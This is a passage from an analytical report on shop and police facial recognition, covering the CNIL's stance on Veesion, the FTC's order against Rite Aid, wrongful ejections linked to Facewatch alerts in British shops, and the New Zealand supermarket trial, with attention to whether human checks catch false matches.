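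Shopkeepers mostly report financial results. Euronews (2026) spoke to a supermarket owner who had lost nearly €60,000 in his first year without the technology and said losses had since fallen by about half. A Paris pharmacist pays €200 a month and estimates she saves €4,000 a year, as well as the cost of a guard. These savings may be real, but they don't measure accuracy. Thieves may stay away because they know about the cameras, and losses can fall even if staff wrongly confront many customers. An independent test would need to count both the thefts the software missed and the honest customers staff approached.

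The CNIL's main objection is that these cameras analyse personal data on a massive scale, and it says shops may not use them without a specific law. Having an employee check the alerts doesn't answer this objection, which would remain even if every alert were correct, because the software analyses every customer's movements before it raises any alert. The CNIL also doesn't accept that customers agree to the analysis by entering the shop. *Walking through a store aisle does not mean I have consented* (Baqué, 2025) takes its title from an interview with Nacera Bekhat, who heads the CNIL's work on the digital economy.

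Veesion went to court after the CNIL found that its software did not comply with data protection law. On 21 June 2024, an urgent-applications judge at the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, rejected its request, finding no serious doubt about the legality of the CNIL's position. Veesion could not rely on the Olympics law, which covered only the safety of people at certain events. The decision was preliminary, but it leaves Veesion with a weaker case than Euronews suggests by calling the technology's legal status a grey area.

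### The law after the experiment

The original authorisation for the Olympics experiment ended on 31 March 2025. The Comité d'évaluation considered that police could use the alert software in real time only under that experiment, so any later use depends on a new law. The committee also thought the software probably fell outside the high-risk category of the European Union's AI Act.

A report by the Sénat, the upper house of parliament, found the results too limited and patchy to justify either keeping the system or abandoning it, and saw reasons to extend the experiment. A report by the Assemblée nationale, the lower house, similarly called a verdict premature. The question came up again in the bill for the 2030 Winter Games, and an Assemblée nationale report on that bill discusses using the software at those games.

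An extension would produce better evidence only if the users measured what they failed to measure in 2024. The Paris police also want to use the software for everyday incidents. During the Olympics, a stone marten damaged fibre-optic cables near the Château de Vincennes three nights in a row. Before they knew the cause, police considered setting up an alert for anyone who approached, but the law didn't clearly allow it and the paperwork would have taken too long. Officers identified the animal by looking through the camera footage instead.

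Under the CNIL's position, automatic video analysis remains prohibited in shops until a separate law authorising it takes effect. In January 2026, *Proposition de loi visant à améliorer la protection des commerçants* (Midy, 2026) presented the rapporteur's work on a bill to allow it in shops and shopping centres that are particularly exposed to theft and assault. A committee of the Assemblée nationale approved the bill with changes, but Euronews reported in February 2026 that France still had no law authorising the software in shops.

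## Rite Aid: store employees told to act on alerts

The American case against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid was about wrong alerts and the employees who acted on them, unlike the CNIL's objection to the cameras in French shops. From about October 2012 until July 2020, Rite Aid used live facial recognition in hundreds of its stores to spot people it suspected of shoplifting or other crimes. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer protection law, sued the company in December 2023 and announced a settlement the same day.

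Most public information about the system comes from the complaint attached to the FTC's *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2024). Because the case settled, the court never ruled on whether the complaint was accurate. Rite Aid neither admitted nor denied the allegations, except for the facts that gave the court authority over the case. In a statement quoted in VentureBeat's *FTC bans Rite Aid from using facial recognition surveillance for five years*, the company said it "fundamentally disagree[d] with the facial recognition allegations". It said the system was a pilot programme in a limited number of stores and that it had stopped using the technology more than three years earlier.

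Nearly eight years is a long time for a pilot, even if hundreds of stores may count as a limited number for a chain that had thousands. According to the complaint, the actual pilot covered only a few stores, and Rite Aid expanded the system without first measuring how often its alerts were wrong.

### Building the watchlist

Rite Aid's watchlist contained people it believed had committed or attempted a crime in one of its stores, and some whom the police had asked businesses to look out for. Each entry, called an enrolment, held a face image and, where known, the person's name, year of birth and alleged behaviour. The FTC alleges that the company trained security staff to add as many people as they could. The watchlist came to hold tens of thousands of people or more, and Rite Aid generally kept their images indefinitely.

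Employees took many of the images from security cameras or with their phones. Some photographed a driving licence or a picture on a video monitor. Rite Aid's rules required even lighting, a neutral expression, no glasses and both ears visible, which was hard to achieve when the person wasn't posing for the camera. One employee told the software vendor that most of the images enrolled from the facial recognition cameras were inadequate. The cameras didn't adjust to changes in daylight, and many of the incidents happened at night, when the pictures were worst.

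A poor enrolment image makes matching harder for both the software and the employee, who must compare the customer with the same blurred image. It can also cause false alerts in many stores at once. A Rite Aid executive complained to the vendor that one enrolment had caused "dozens of false alerts" on the day an employee uploaded it. That enrolment carried an instruction to contact the police.

### The alert on the phone

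When a customer's similarity score cleared a threshold that Rite Aid had chosen with its vendors, the system sent an alert to employees' work phones. The alert generally showed the enrolment image, the new camera image and an instruction, but not the score. The complaint lists four kinds of instruction:

- "Approach and Identify", which meant asking the person to leave and calling the police if they refused;
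- "Observe and Provide Customer Service";
- "Pharmacy Patient – Escort to Pharmacy";
- "911 Alert" or "Potentially Violent", which meant notifying the police.

Most enrolments carried the first instruction. Employees were supposed to follow an instruction only if they believed the match was accurate, so on paper Rite Aid had a human in the loop.

Before asking a customer to leave, Rite Aid employees were supposed to call out the name in the database, but they weren't required to check the customer's identification. This is a weak test, because silence could mean that the match was wrong or that a thief chose not to respond. Employees often had no name to call out. By July 2020 most enrolments lacked one, and employees had recorded thousands of cases of asking someone to leave because of a nameless enrolment.

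Employees also exceeded their instructions. Between December 2019 and July 2020, when the instructions in an alert were only to observe a customer or provide customer service, employees recorded asking the customer to leave more often than observing them.

### One face in 130 stores

According to the complaint, a single enrolment set off more than 900 alerts in five days, in over 130 stores from New York to Los Angeles. In several cases, employees acted on these alerts, including by asking customers to leave.

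Anyone looking at all 900 alerts together would have known, without comparing any faces, that most were false. But each store received only about seven on average over the five days, and an employee there could have thought a banned customer kept coming back.

The FTC gives details of three other enrolments that raised many alerts far from where employees had created them.

| Enrolled in | Alerts | Where the alerts occurred | What employees recorded |
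|---|---|---|---|
| The Bronx, New York, May 2020 | Over 1,000 by July 2020 | Over 99% in or near Los Angeles | An outcome for under 3% of alerts, always "Bad Match" |
| Near Seattle, November 2019 | Hundreds, December 2019 to July 2020 | Over half in or near New York City, under 10% in or near Seattle | No outcome for most; over three-quarters of the rest "Bad Match" |
| Norfolk, Virginia, November 2019 | Hundreds, December 2019 to July 2020 | Mostly in or near Detroit, New York City and Philadelphia | No outcome for most; over 100 "Bad Matches" |

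Employees still acted on some alerts from the Seattle and Norfolk enrolments. They watched customers more closely because of the Seattle alerts and barred some customers from stores because of the Norfolk ones.

Across all enrolments, the system raised more than 5,000 alerts between December 2019 and July 2020 in stores over 100 miles from the one that had enrolled the person. Some of these could have been correct, since people travel. The complaint's stronger evidence of false alerts is the more than 2,000 that came soon before or after another alert for the same enrolment, in places too far apart for one person to have plausibly visited both. At least one alert in each such pair was almost certainly false.

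These figures don't give an error rate to compare with those of the police deployments, because employees recorded no outcome for about two-thirds of alerts. They marked thousands of others as false, which shows that the human check sometimes worked. But an employee could have marked an alert "Bad Match" after confronting the customer, so the records don't show how many false alerts employees caught before acting on them.

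### The customers affected

About 80% of Rite Aid's stores were in areas where white people were the largest ethnic group, but about 60% of the stores with facial recognition were in other areas. A store in one of those other areas was about six times as likely to have the system, so customers there would have faced more false alerts even if the software had been equally accurate for everyone. Rite Aid had prioritized stores in what it called "urban" areas and along public transport routes.

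The evidence that the software was less accurate for some groups is indirect. Alerts were more likely to have low similarity scores in areas where black or Asian people were the largest group, and when the enrolled person had a typically feminine name. Low-scoring alerts were more likely to be false. The FTC stated in its press release that the system was more likely to produce false alerts in stores in black and Asian communities. That is a reasonable inference, but the complaint doesn't give measured false alert rates for each group.

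In one case, the system matched a black woman to an enrolment image that employees described as showing "a white lady with blonde hair". The employees called the police and asked the woman to leave before they realised the alert was false.

The FTC alleges that employees followed other customers around the store, searched them, accused them of theft in front of their children or colleagues, or called the police. A customer told to leave a pharmacy may also go without medicine. In one case, employees stopped and searched an 11-year-old girl after a false alert. Her mother said she missed work because the girl was so upset. Several customers believed that racial profiling had led to the stops. One wrote, "I feel different from this experience when I walk into a store now".

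### Why the check failed

Rite Aid's employees probably did face some lookalikes. But the system also matched a Black woman to a white woman with blonde hair, which suggests that some employees acted on alerts without carefully comparing the pictures.

Rite Aid's policy called for one to two hours of training, but the company almost never verified that employees had received it. According to the complaint, the training materials mostly covered how to use the websites and apps and how to enrol people. They covered false alerts only briefly, if at all, and never covered how to compare faces or how bias can affect the comparison. Some people used the system without authorisation or training.

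The second vendor's alerts did include a warning, with the words "PROBABLE match" and "Discretion is advised". But "probable" suggests that most alerts were right, and Rite Aid had no test results to support that. The first vendor disclaimed all responsibility for misidentification in its contract. Rite Aid used the technology without asking either vendor for evidence of its accuracy.

Employees also generally didn't see the similarity score. Seeing a low score could have prompted them to look more closely, but seeing a high one might have discouraged them from checking. Raising the threshold would have been a safer way to deal with low-scoring alerts, though the system would also have missed more correct matches.

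Unlike police officers in Cannes, Rite Aid employees were not overwhelmed with alerts. The Bronx enrolment generated about 1,000 alerts, nearly 5% of the total over about two months, which implies roughly 20,000 alerts in all. More than 200 stores used the system, so each averaged one or two alerts a day. An employee would usually have had time to look at two photographs, though perhaps not while serving a queue of customers.

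The lack of feedback probably did more damage. Rite Aid's first system had no way to record whether an alert was right. The second did, and company policy required employees to use it for every alert, but Rite Aid didn't enforce the policy. Enrolments also stayed active after employees had repeatedly marked the resulting alerts as false, so one employee could correctly reject an alert and another could still act on the next false alert from the same enrolment. Similarly, at Kenwood High School, police came after safety staff had cancelled a gun alert.

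A central team could have switched off the enrolment after seeing the same face appear in New York and Los Angeles on the same day. Rite Aid could also have had each store compare customers only with people enrolled nearby. That would have prevented the more than 5,000 alerts that matched customers to people enrolled over 100 miles away, but it would also have missed some thieves who travelled.

### What the order requires

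The FTC charged Rite Aid with unfair practices, which under US law means causing substantial harm that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that isn't outweighed by benefits. Customers could not easily avoid a system they didn't know about, and the FTC alleges that Rite Aid told employees not to reveal it. The FTC didn't have to prove that the software made the decisions, because a company can treat customers unfairly even with a person involved at every step if it has no good reason to trust the alerts or the people checking them.

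A federal judge signed the order on 23 February 2024. It banned Rite Aid from using facial recognition in its shops or online for five years and required the company to delete the images it had collected, along with any algorithms derived from them. The order did not include a fine or compensation for customers. Rite Aid was in bankruptcy proceedings at the time.

Rite Aid also had to meet a long list of conditions before using any other automated biometric surveillance system, or facial recognition once the ban ended. The definition of such a system covers those that analyse bodies, voices or characteristic movements for security purposes, "notwithstanding any assistance by a human being", so having an employee approve each alert would not exempt Rite Aid from the conditions.

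Several of the conditions deal directly with the employee's check:

- Training at least once a year must cover how to judge whether an alert is wrong, the limits of the system, and automation bias.
- Rite Aid must record any decision by the company on whether an alert was wrong, and what employees did because of it.
- It must review employees' actions at least once a year and stop anyone whose use of the system increases the risk to customers.
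- It must test the system before use and every year, in realistic conditions that take account of the employees' role, and measure differences between demographic groups.
- It must review the watchlist at least monthly and remove any image linked to two or more false alerts.

Training would probably have prevented some of the crudest mistakes, but the laboratory evidence gives little reason to expect that it would make employees much better at telling lookalikes apart. The testing rule is more promising because the company must verify alerts with other evidence, such as official identification. But the order only requires the company to measure how often the system is wrong, not how many false alerts employees stop or how many correct ones they reject. Rite Aid could have calculated both numbers by comparing the test results with employees' decisions.

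With a limit of two false alerts, each rejection would bring an image closer to removal and so help protect later customers. Employees recorded outcomes for fewer than 3% of the Bronx alerts, but if those outcomes were spread evenly, the second "Bad Match" would probably have come within the first 100 alerts. Removing the image then would have prevented about 900 more. Automatic suspension after the second false alert would work better than a monthly review, because several hundred alerts could occur before the review. However, the rule ignores correct alerts, and in a large chain even a good image might eventually cause two false ones.

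The order's notice and complaint rules would let customers help check whether alerts are right. Rite Aid would have to notify people it enrolled and explain why. If it acted on an alert in a way that could harm someone, it would have to give that person written notice beforehand or at the time, explaining how the alert had led to the action and how to complain. The order allows exceptions for safety concerns or the nature of the incident, which a company could interpret broadly. Rite Aid would have seven days to acknowledge a complaint and another 30 to state whether the alert was wrong.

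These rules would help someone like the mother of the 11-year-old find out what happened, but only after the search. The FTC used the case to urge other companies to test and monitor such systems, but its order binds only Rite Aid and doesn't require employees to check a customer's identification before asking them to leave. Such a check would have been of little use with most of Rite Aid's enrolments, which had no name to compare with the identification. A shop could deal with this by allowing employees to observe customers, but not remove them, when an alert comes from an enrolment without a name.

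## Facewatch in British shops: when the company blames human error

Rite Aid ran its own watchlist, and its alerts went straight to employees' phones. In Britain, Sainsbury's, Home Bargains, B&M and other chains buy live facial recognition from Facewatch. Facewatch keeps one watchlist for all of them and says it checks matches before they reach a shop. When staff throw out an innocent customer anyway, Facewatch and the retailer usually reply that the technology worked and someone in the shop made a mistake.

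More than 125 retail businesses use Facewatch. It sent them 297,433 alerts between January and June 2026, about 1,643 a day, according to IBTimes UK's *Sainsbury's AI Facial Recognition Flags Innocent Shopper as Shoplifter*.

### From a theft report to an alert

Shop staff start a watchlist entry by uploading pictures of a person with a witness statement that sets out the offence and their reasons for suspecting that person. Facewatch's *Our Commitment to Personal Privacy* says the company reviews every report to make sure it shows both. An entry doesn't need a conviction or a police report. It normally lasts up to 12 months after the person's last recorded incident, or two years if the incident involved a weapon, an injury or a threat of either.

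Facewatch then uses the entry to raise alerts in nearby shops. An older report, Biometric Update's *Facewatch counters Big Brother Watch’s biometric surveillance claims, plans expansion*, gives the distance as 8 miles in London and up to 46 miles in rural areas. Rite Aid had no such limit, but even a circle with an 8-mile radius covers about a third of Greater London.

When a customer walks in, the software compares their face with the list, and a second algorithm checks any match. According to the privacy notice, the shop gets an alert only if the similarity is at least 99% or a Facewatch analyst considers the faces a match. Elsewhere, the notice says that a trained Facewatch employee checks all alerts. If the first version is right, a match that scores 99% can reach a shop before anyone at Facewatch looks at it. The shop manager would then be the only human check on the highest-scoring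 lookalikes, which people found hardest to reject in the experiment by Edakoth and colleagues.

Biometric Update's *Facewatch retail facial recognition to notify police of repeat offender matches* reports that, according to Facewatch's chief executive, Nick Fisher, alerts arrive within four seconds, down from an average of nine in January. That leaves an analyst very little time to compare two faces.

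The alert shows the manager one or more face images, a gallery of earlier pictures, the type of offence, any warning about violence, and a number that Facewatch calls "the percentage of certainty that the images are a match". This number is a similarity score, but a busy manager could easily mistake it for the probability that the match is correct. The manager can press "no match" to remove the alert; otherwise it disappears within an hour. The shop's own rules determine whether the manager does nothing, watches the customer or tells them to leave.

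### Warren Rajah: an alert about someone else

On 27 January 2026, three Sainsbury's employees approached Warren Rajah, a 42-year-old data professional, at the chain's Elephant and Castle branch in south London. One of them looked back and forth between him and a phone, then nodded to her colleagues. They took his shopping and told him to leave. When he asked why, they pointed to a poster about facial recognition and told him to contact Facewatch, according to Pavlyuk's *Sainsbury's ejects man misidentified as offender*.

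The alert was about another man who was in the shop at the same time, according to a Press Association report carried by Newswav. Facewatch found that Rajah was not on its database and had not set off any alerts. If so, the software had not confused him with anyone, and the mistake happened when staff looked for the person in the alert.

Shop staff must decide whether the person the camera filmed is the person on the watchlist, and then work out which customer in the shop that person is. A police officer next to a camera van usually still has the person in view, but a shop manager may be several aisles away and may not start looking until minutes later. The employee with the phone was able to compare the picture with Rajah's face but still got it wrong, as some passport officers did in the test by White, Kemp and colleagues.

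Searching a crowded shop carries more risk of a mistake than making a single comparison, because the risk grows with every customer the manager looks at. Suppose, as an invented figure, that a manager has a 1% chance of mistaking any one customer for the person in the alert. If they pass 30 other customers, the chance of stopping an innocent one is about 26%. If the listed person has already left, everyone the manager considers is innocent.

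Knowing what a customer is wearing would make the search easier, since they will still have the same coat on a few minutes later. Facewatch's description of its alerts mentions only facial images. Adding a full-length picture from the entrance would be a cheap improvement, if shops don't have one already.

Facewatch told Rajah that it "did not play any part" in staff approaching him. This claim goes too far, since the staff were looking for someone only because Facewatch had sent them an alert. Sainsbury's apologised, said it was the first time a store manager had approached the wrong person, and arranged more training for the branch's managers.

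### Matt Arnold: a red circle on the screen

On 6 August, Matt Arnold, a 46-year-old comedy promoter, had scanned his shopping and loyalty card at a self-service checkout in the East Dulwich branch and was waiting for someone to approve the alcohol. Two managers told him they couldn't serve him because of an incident earlier in the week. Arnold says they told him the AI had identified him.

In Asian Trader's *Sainsbury’s pauses Facewatch system in East Dulwich store after customer wrongly challenged*, Facewatch said that "a correct alert was sent to the retailer" and that the retailer then made an error in handling and communicating it. IBTimes UK's *Sainsbury's Facing Scrutiny Over 200-Store Facial Recognition Expansion After Misidentification Chaos* reports more specifically that the system had identified another person and staff approached Arnold by mistake, which would make his case the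 same as Rajah's.

But in LBC's *Sainsbury's suspends facial recognition technology at south London branch*, Arnold says he looked back from the entrance and saw an alert on an overhead monitor with a red circle around his own face. This is hard to reconcile with an alert about somebody else. The monitor may have circled every face it detected, whether or not it matched the watchlist. The software may have matched Arnold to another person's entry, which would make the alert false and Facewatch's statement wrong. Or the shop may have put Arnold on the watchlist by mistake after the earlier incident. The software would then have recognised him correctly, which fits both the circle and the phrase "a correct alert", but not the report that the alert was about another person.

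The public evidence doesn't show which of these happened. Arnold was under stress, but his description is specific. Facewatch says it keeps alerts for seven days so that its analysts can check them, so the record should still have existed when Sainsbury's apologised the next day. Neither company has said publicly what the alert showed.

If the companies are right, the managers told Arnold that a machine had identified him when they had picked him out themselves. The machine's reputation for accuracy would then have made their guess seem more reliable. Arnold was paying for his shopping and had used his loyalty card. A shoplifter might do both, but the managers had reason to check again. A friend came back about five minutes later and bought the same goods.

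Sainsbury's says that when it receives a complaint, it asks Facewatch to suspend the system in the store involved while it investigates and trains staff. Facewatch confirmed to TechRadar that alerts at East Dulwich had resumed by October (*Sainsbury’s 'dangerous' facial recognition is back, months after ejecting an innocent shopper*).

### The right face and a false accusation

In May 2025, staff at a Home Bargains shop in Salford ordered Danielle Horan to leave. More than a week later, another branch in Manchester refused to let her in. Saatchi and Quinn report in *High street chain apologises over facial recognition ban* that she was on a watchlist for allegedly stealing two packs of toilet rolls worth £10, which she had paid for. Their article says that the software falsely identified her as a thief, but it recognised her correctly, and the false theft allegation came from the shop.

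A manager who compared Horan's face with the picture in the alert would have correctly concluded that it showed her, and so would a specialist examiner. Checking the face more carefully could not have caught the mistake, as in the case of the man in Jacksonville whose photographs a sex offender had copied.

Other shoppers have had similar experiences to Horan's. B&M staff in Cardiff wrongly added Byron Long to the watchlist in 2025. They accused him of stealing goods worth £75 on a visit when he had bought a £7 packet of cat treats, and security footage confirmed that he had paid, according to SmarterArticles' blog post *Facial Recognition in Shops* (2026). In Chester, Home Bargains told Ian Clayton to leave over a theft he had nothing to do with. Facewatch later said he should not have been on the system, Foran and Ferguson report in *I was wrongly labelled a thief after face scan*.

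Innocent people on the list may also set off a disproportionate share of alerts, because they have no reason to stay away. Sainsbury's *We must put safety first in our stores* (2026) reports that 92% of offenders did not return to the company's two trial stores. Suppose a watchlist has 1,000 entries, of which ten are false accusations. If 92% of the 990 offenders stay away, about 79 come back. If all ten innocent people keep shopping there, they make up about one in nine of the listed people who walk in, though they are only 1% of the list. That 1% is an assumption, because nobody has published the real share of false entries.

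Facewatch's review of each new entry should catch these mistakes, but its reviewers depend on what the shop sends them. A clip may show a customer leaving with toilet rolls, while the proof that she paid is in the till records. Facewatch could refuse to activate a theft entry until the shop has checked those records. This might delay an entry by a day, but the company could exempt reports of violence.

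Big Brother Watch says in *My mum is "scared to go shopping alone"* (2025) that Facewatch did no independent check before listing a 64-year-old woman over paracetamol worth 39p. Till records also wouldn't stop an employee who invents an incident. A former security guard told the Guardian that shops had listed innocent people for "malicious reasons", according to Big Brother Watch's *Innocent people are being wrongly placed on facial recognition watchlists* (2026). That is one person's claim, but a shop that can list anyone on its own word needs a safeguard against malicious listings.

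### What 99.98% leaves out

Sainsbury's and Facewatch answer complaints by saying the system is 99.98% accurate. Facewatch produced the figure itself, and IBTimes UK's *Supermarket Chain Suspends Live Facial Recognition Scanners* describes its source as live retail testing of two algorithms with human review. The explanation omits how many faces or alerts the company tested, how it identified wrong matches, and whether it counts missed offenders as errors.

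Facewatch also doesn't say what the remaining 0.02% is a share of. If it is a share of alerts, the system sent about 59 false ones in the first half of 2026. If it is a share of shoppers, the software could wrongly flag one in every 5,000. Police cameras in Western Australia raised only about one alert for every 4,700 faces, so in a shop with that alert rate, nearly all the alerts could be false without contradicting the claim. British shops probably get more alerts per customer, but nobody can check unless Facewatch publishes the number of faces scanned. Arnold objected that even a 0.2% error rate would affect a lot of people when millions shop at Sainsbury's each week. The advertised rate is a tenth of that, and his argument works only if the rate is a share of shoppers.

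Facewatch says the remaining 0.02% is a tolerance band, not a true misidentification rate, and that further checks filter out these cases before alerts reach staff. But it also says the figure already includes human review, so it is unclear which further checks it means. Its website earlier gave 99.87% in live conditions, then 99.97% for people and software together. Going from 99.87% to 99.98% would mean that errors fell by a factor of more than six. Better software or a different way of counting could explain that.

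Most importantly, the 99.98% accuracy figure doesn't count mistakes made after an alert reaches a shop worker's device. By the companies' account, the alerts that led staff to Rajah and Arnold were accurate, as was any alert about Horan. Staff could eject an innocent person after every alert without changing the figure.

Fisher gave a different figure when the Guardian asked about several wrongly accused shoppers, comparing "three errors" with more than 500,000 alerts a year, according to Retail Gazette's *Shoppers wrongly accused of theft by facial recognition systems*. Those three were only the cases the newspaper had asked about. Big Brother Watch said in May 2026 that 21 wrongly flagged people had contacted it over the past year. If Facewatch's own accuracy figure refers to alerts, it implies about 100 false alerts a year, not counting any mistakes by shop staff.

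Some of the errors come from Facewatch rather than shop staff. In May 2024, Home Bargains staff searched a teenage girl's bag, accused her of theft and told her to leave. According to Big Brother Watch's *Shops’ use of live facial recognition* (2024), Facewatch admitted that both its software and its "super-recogniser", an employee chosen for an exceptional ability to match faces, had got it wrong. The error rate could still be very low, but the case shows that a false match can get past Facewatch's own reviewer.

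Facewatch could publish more useful numbers without identifying anyone, such as how often managers press "no match", how often they approach a customer, and how often that customer turns out to be the wrong person or to have done nothing. Sainsbury's already logs reported misidentifications. Test alerts with known lookalikes would show how many false matches managers fail to reject.

### The shops' case

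The retailers' strongest argument is the danger to their staff. In interim results from a survey by the shopworkers' union Usdaw, 71% of staff had experienced verbal abuse, 48% had received threats and 9% had been assaulted. The British Retail Consortium, a trade body, counts around 1,600 incidents of violence and abuse a day, up from 455 in 2019–20. Shops also lose an estimated £2.2 billion a year to theft.

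Sainsbury's says that theft, harm, aggression and antisocial behaviour fell by 46% in its first two trial stores. Facewatch claims reductions of 30% to 50% in violent and aggressive incidents where shops use its system, and Home Bargains reports 36%. Police-recorded shoplifting fell by only 4% nationally in the year to March 2026, so the national trend can't explain the much larger fall at Sainsbury's. But Sainsbury's logged the incidents itself, in two stores over about four months, and there are no published results from similar stores without the cameras. If it chose those stores after a bad spell, incidents might have fallen somewhat anyway.

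The claim that 92% of offenders stayed away has another weakness, because a camera can't count people who hide their faces. Ben Lawrence, who runs a petrol station in Southampton, told Forecourt Trader that thieves soon noticed the Facewatch camera at his door and covered their faces when they came in. He put a second camera in the meat aisle, where thieves haven't noticed it.

Retailers also disagree about whether alerts help. Paul Gerrard of the Co-op Group told a parliamentary committee that his company had no plans to use live facial recognition because it "cannot see what intervention it would drive helpfully". He also warned that confronting people after an alert could expose staff to more violence. Shops could keep some of the deterrent effect with less risk if staff greeted or watched flagged customers and ejected only people with a record of violence. They could also require a second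 employee to confirm the match, as New Zealand supermarkets did in a trial.

A YouGov survey commissioned by Facewatch found that 66% of adults would support the cameras if shops kept images only of known repeat offenders. The system doesn't quite meet that condition, because Facewatch keeps pictures of unlisted customers' faces for up to seven days, although it deletes their biometric data at once. The woman accused over the paracetamol also got onto the watchlist after a single alleged theft.

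### Getting off the list

Customers have to discover which company made the mistake before they can get it corrected. The table shows what happened to five of them.

| Customer | Shop | Source of the error | How the customer found out or cleared their name | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warren Rajah | Sainsbury's | Staff approached the wrong person | Sent Facewatch his passport and a photograph | Apology, £75 voucher |
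| Matt Arnold | Sainsbury's | Disputed | Head office contacted him the next day | Apology, £150 in vouchers |
| Danielle Horan | Home Bargains | False accusation | Sent Facewatch a photograph, then emailed for days | Ban lifted, £100 voucher |
| Byron Long | B&M | False accusation | Security footage showed that he had paid | Apology, £25 voucher, which he refused |
| Ian Clayton | Home Bargains | False accusation | Facewatch sent him his record | Record deleted |

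Facewatch says the law requires it to check people's identity before telling them whether they are on its database, and that it deletes their identity documents immediately afterwards. The check is reasonable, because without it anyone could send in a neighbour's photograph and learn whether a shop suspected the neighbour of theft. But Rajah's request could only establish that Facewatch held nothing about him. Sainsbury's had the explanation for his ejection, and its staff had sent him to Facewatch instead of giving it. Retailers could avoid this by checking the alert again in the shop and giving anyone they eject a written reason and a contact at the retailer.

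Horan believes she would still be banned if she hadn't persisted. People who give up don't appear in anyone's count of errors, and some may not understand why staff are watching them. BBC reporters asked 50 shoppers leaving Home Bargains about Facewatch. Only five knew the shop used it, although 40 said they were happy for it to scan their faces.

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) investigated Facewatch before any of these cases. It had told Facewatch that the company had breached eight provisions of data protection law, including those on fairness, criminal offence data and the rights of children, according to its closure letter of 28 March 2023 (ICO, 2023). The ICO accepted that preventing crime was a legitimate purpose, welcomed the changes Facewatch had made or promised, and took no regulatory action. Some later coverage overstates this outcome by treating it as official approval.

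The changes Facewatch had to make are redacted in the published letter. Big Brother Watch and a lawyer for the woman accused over the paracetamol say the ICO told the company to list only serious or repeat offenders. If so, it is hard to explain why she was listed. The ICO also said in the letter that it would revisit the matter if it received reports of further incidents. It has since received complaints on behalf of her and Long, but no enforcement action against Facewatch is publicly known. The ICO has promised more guidance for retailers, and Facewatch says it supports tighter regulation.

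Use of facial recognition in British shops is growing. Sainsbury's had Facewatch in 55 stores by July 2026 and planned to extend it to as many as 150 more before Christmas, according to Retail Gazette's *Sainsbury’s ramps up facial recognition rollout to tackle shoplifting* (2026). Big Brother Watch's *Tesco to use non-live facial recognition in over 3,000 shops* (2026) reports that Tesco plans to equip 3,000 stores with a different system that searches for faces after an incident instead of raising live alerts.

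Facewatch also plans to alert the police directly when the most serious offenders enter a shop. Its free platform Facewatch Live, described in TechRadar's *‘Cowboy policing’*, lets retailers send police witness statements, footage and files on suspects. The platform could help police build cases against prolific thieves with evidence that doesn't depend on a face match. It could also turn a shop's mistaken accusation into a police matter, so shops should check till records before they share a file.

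## Supermarkets in New Zealand and hardware stores in Australia: a measured trial and a contested check

Facewatch's accuracy figure doesn't cover what shop staff do after they receive an alert. Foodstuffs North Island, a New Zealand co-operative that franchises the New World and PAK'nSAVE supermarkets, recorded at least some of what its stores' staff did. It trialled live facial recognition in 25 of its 328 stores from 8 February to 7 September 2024. It hired the analytics firm Scarlatti to design and evaluate the trial, and New Zealand's Privacy Commissioner, Michael Webster, held an inquiry alongside it.

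Foodstuffs North Island had good reason to collect evidence. Consumer NZ's *Foodstuffs North Island's facial recognition trial* reports that the consumer group found facial recognition in 29 of the company's stores in 2022. A deputy privacy commissioner said then that the company didn't appear to have recorded whether the cameras kept people safe, and that her office wouldn't want a national rollout without a trial.

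### The rules of the trial

Foodstuffs North Island's *Facial Recognition Technology Trial* (2024) sets out who could go on a watchlist. Staff could add people who had assaulted, threatened or abused someone, stolen from the store, damaged property, or returned despite a trespass notice, which bans a person from the premises. They could also add accomplices, such as a getaway driver. Two authorised employees had to agree on each entry. An offender could stay on the list for up to two years and an accomplice for three months. Staff could not add anyone under 18 or anyone they considered vulnerable.

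The written rules allowed the stores to put someone on the watchlist for stealing a chocolate bar, but according to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner's *Supermarket trial of FRT inquiry results announced*, the stores looked only for people who had done serious harm, particularly violent offenders. Webster wanted the written rules to match the practice, and the company's August 2026 rules limit watchlist entries for theft to high-value items.

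Each store had its own watchlist and could not share it. A bad entry could therefore cause false alerts in only one store, whereas a single Rite Aid entry had set off alerts in more than 130 stores. A local list may also make the check easier, because the employees comparing the pictures may already know the person's face. But someone banned from one supermarket for violence can enter another unnoticed, which Facewatch's shared list is meant to prevent.

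The software raised an alert when a customer's similarity score reached 90%. Two specially trained employees then had to confirm that the faces were "reasonably identical" before anyone acted.

### What a second reviewer adds

A second reviewer helps only with mistakes that the first doesn't share. In the hardest part of the experiment by Edakoth and colleagues, one volunteer accepted 21% of false matches and rejected 33% of true ones. If two such people judged each match independently and both had to accept it, they would accept only 4.4% of false matches but reject 55% of true ones, because either person could block a match.

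In practice, the same lookalikes tend to fool both reviewers. If the second person accepted half of the false alerts the first had accepted, 10.5% of all false alerts would get through. The second person may also know the first one's answer, and Howard and colleagues found that another person's answer can sway a reviewer as much as a computer's. Foodstuffs' published procedure requires two people to verify a match, but it doesn't require them to decide separately. Having each employee enter a decision before seeing the other's would be an easy improvement.

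The European Union's AI Act also has a two-person rule for some uses of facial recognition, so the results from these supermarkets are somewhat relevant beyond New Zealand.

### From 226 million scans to nine wrong customers

The table combines the Privacy Commissioner's figures with Scarlatti's results as reported in Foodstuffs North Island's *Facial recognition trial reduces harm by 16%, justifies use*. The number of unconfirmed alerts was calculated by subtraction, and the number of approaches is based on Scarlatti's estimate that staff approached someone after around half of the alerts.

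| Stage | Number | Share of alerts |
|---|---|---|
| Faces scanned, including repeat scans of one person | 225,972,004 | |
| Alerts | 1,742 | 100% |
| Alerts confirmed as matches | 1,208 | 69% |
| Alerts not confirmed | 534 | 31% |
| People approached | about 870 | about 50% |
| Wrong people approached | 9 | 0.5% |
| Wrong people told to leave | 2 | 0.1% |

The first row amounts to about 42,000 scans per store per day, so the system must have scanned most customers many times during one visit. The number of alerts per face therefore can't be compared with police figures. Each store had only about one alert every three days, so overload can't explain the staff's mistakes.

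The check initially appears to have worked very well. If all 534 unconfirmed alerts were false and only nine false alerts got through, staff stopped 98% of the false alerts, a far higher share than officers did in London or Western Australia.

But the same counts also fit a check that achieved nothing. If the software was wrong only nine times, staff caught none of its errors and failed to confirm 534 of its 1,742 correct alerts, or 31%. That rate is plausible, since at the laboratory volunteers' 33% rejection rate, staff would have confirmed about 1,167 correct alerts, close to the actual 1,208.

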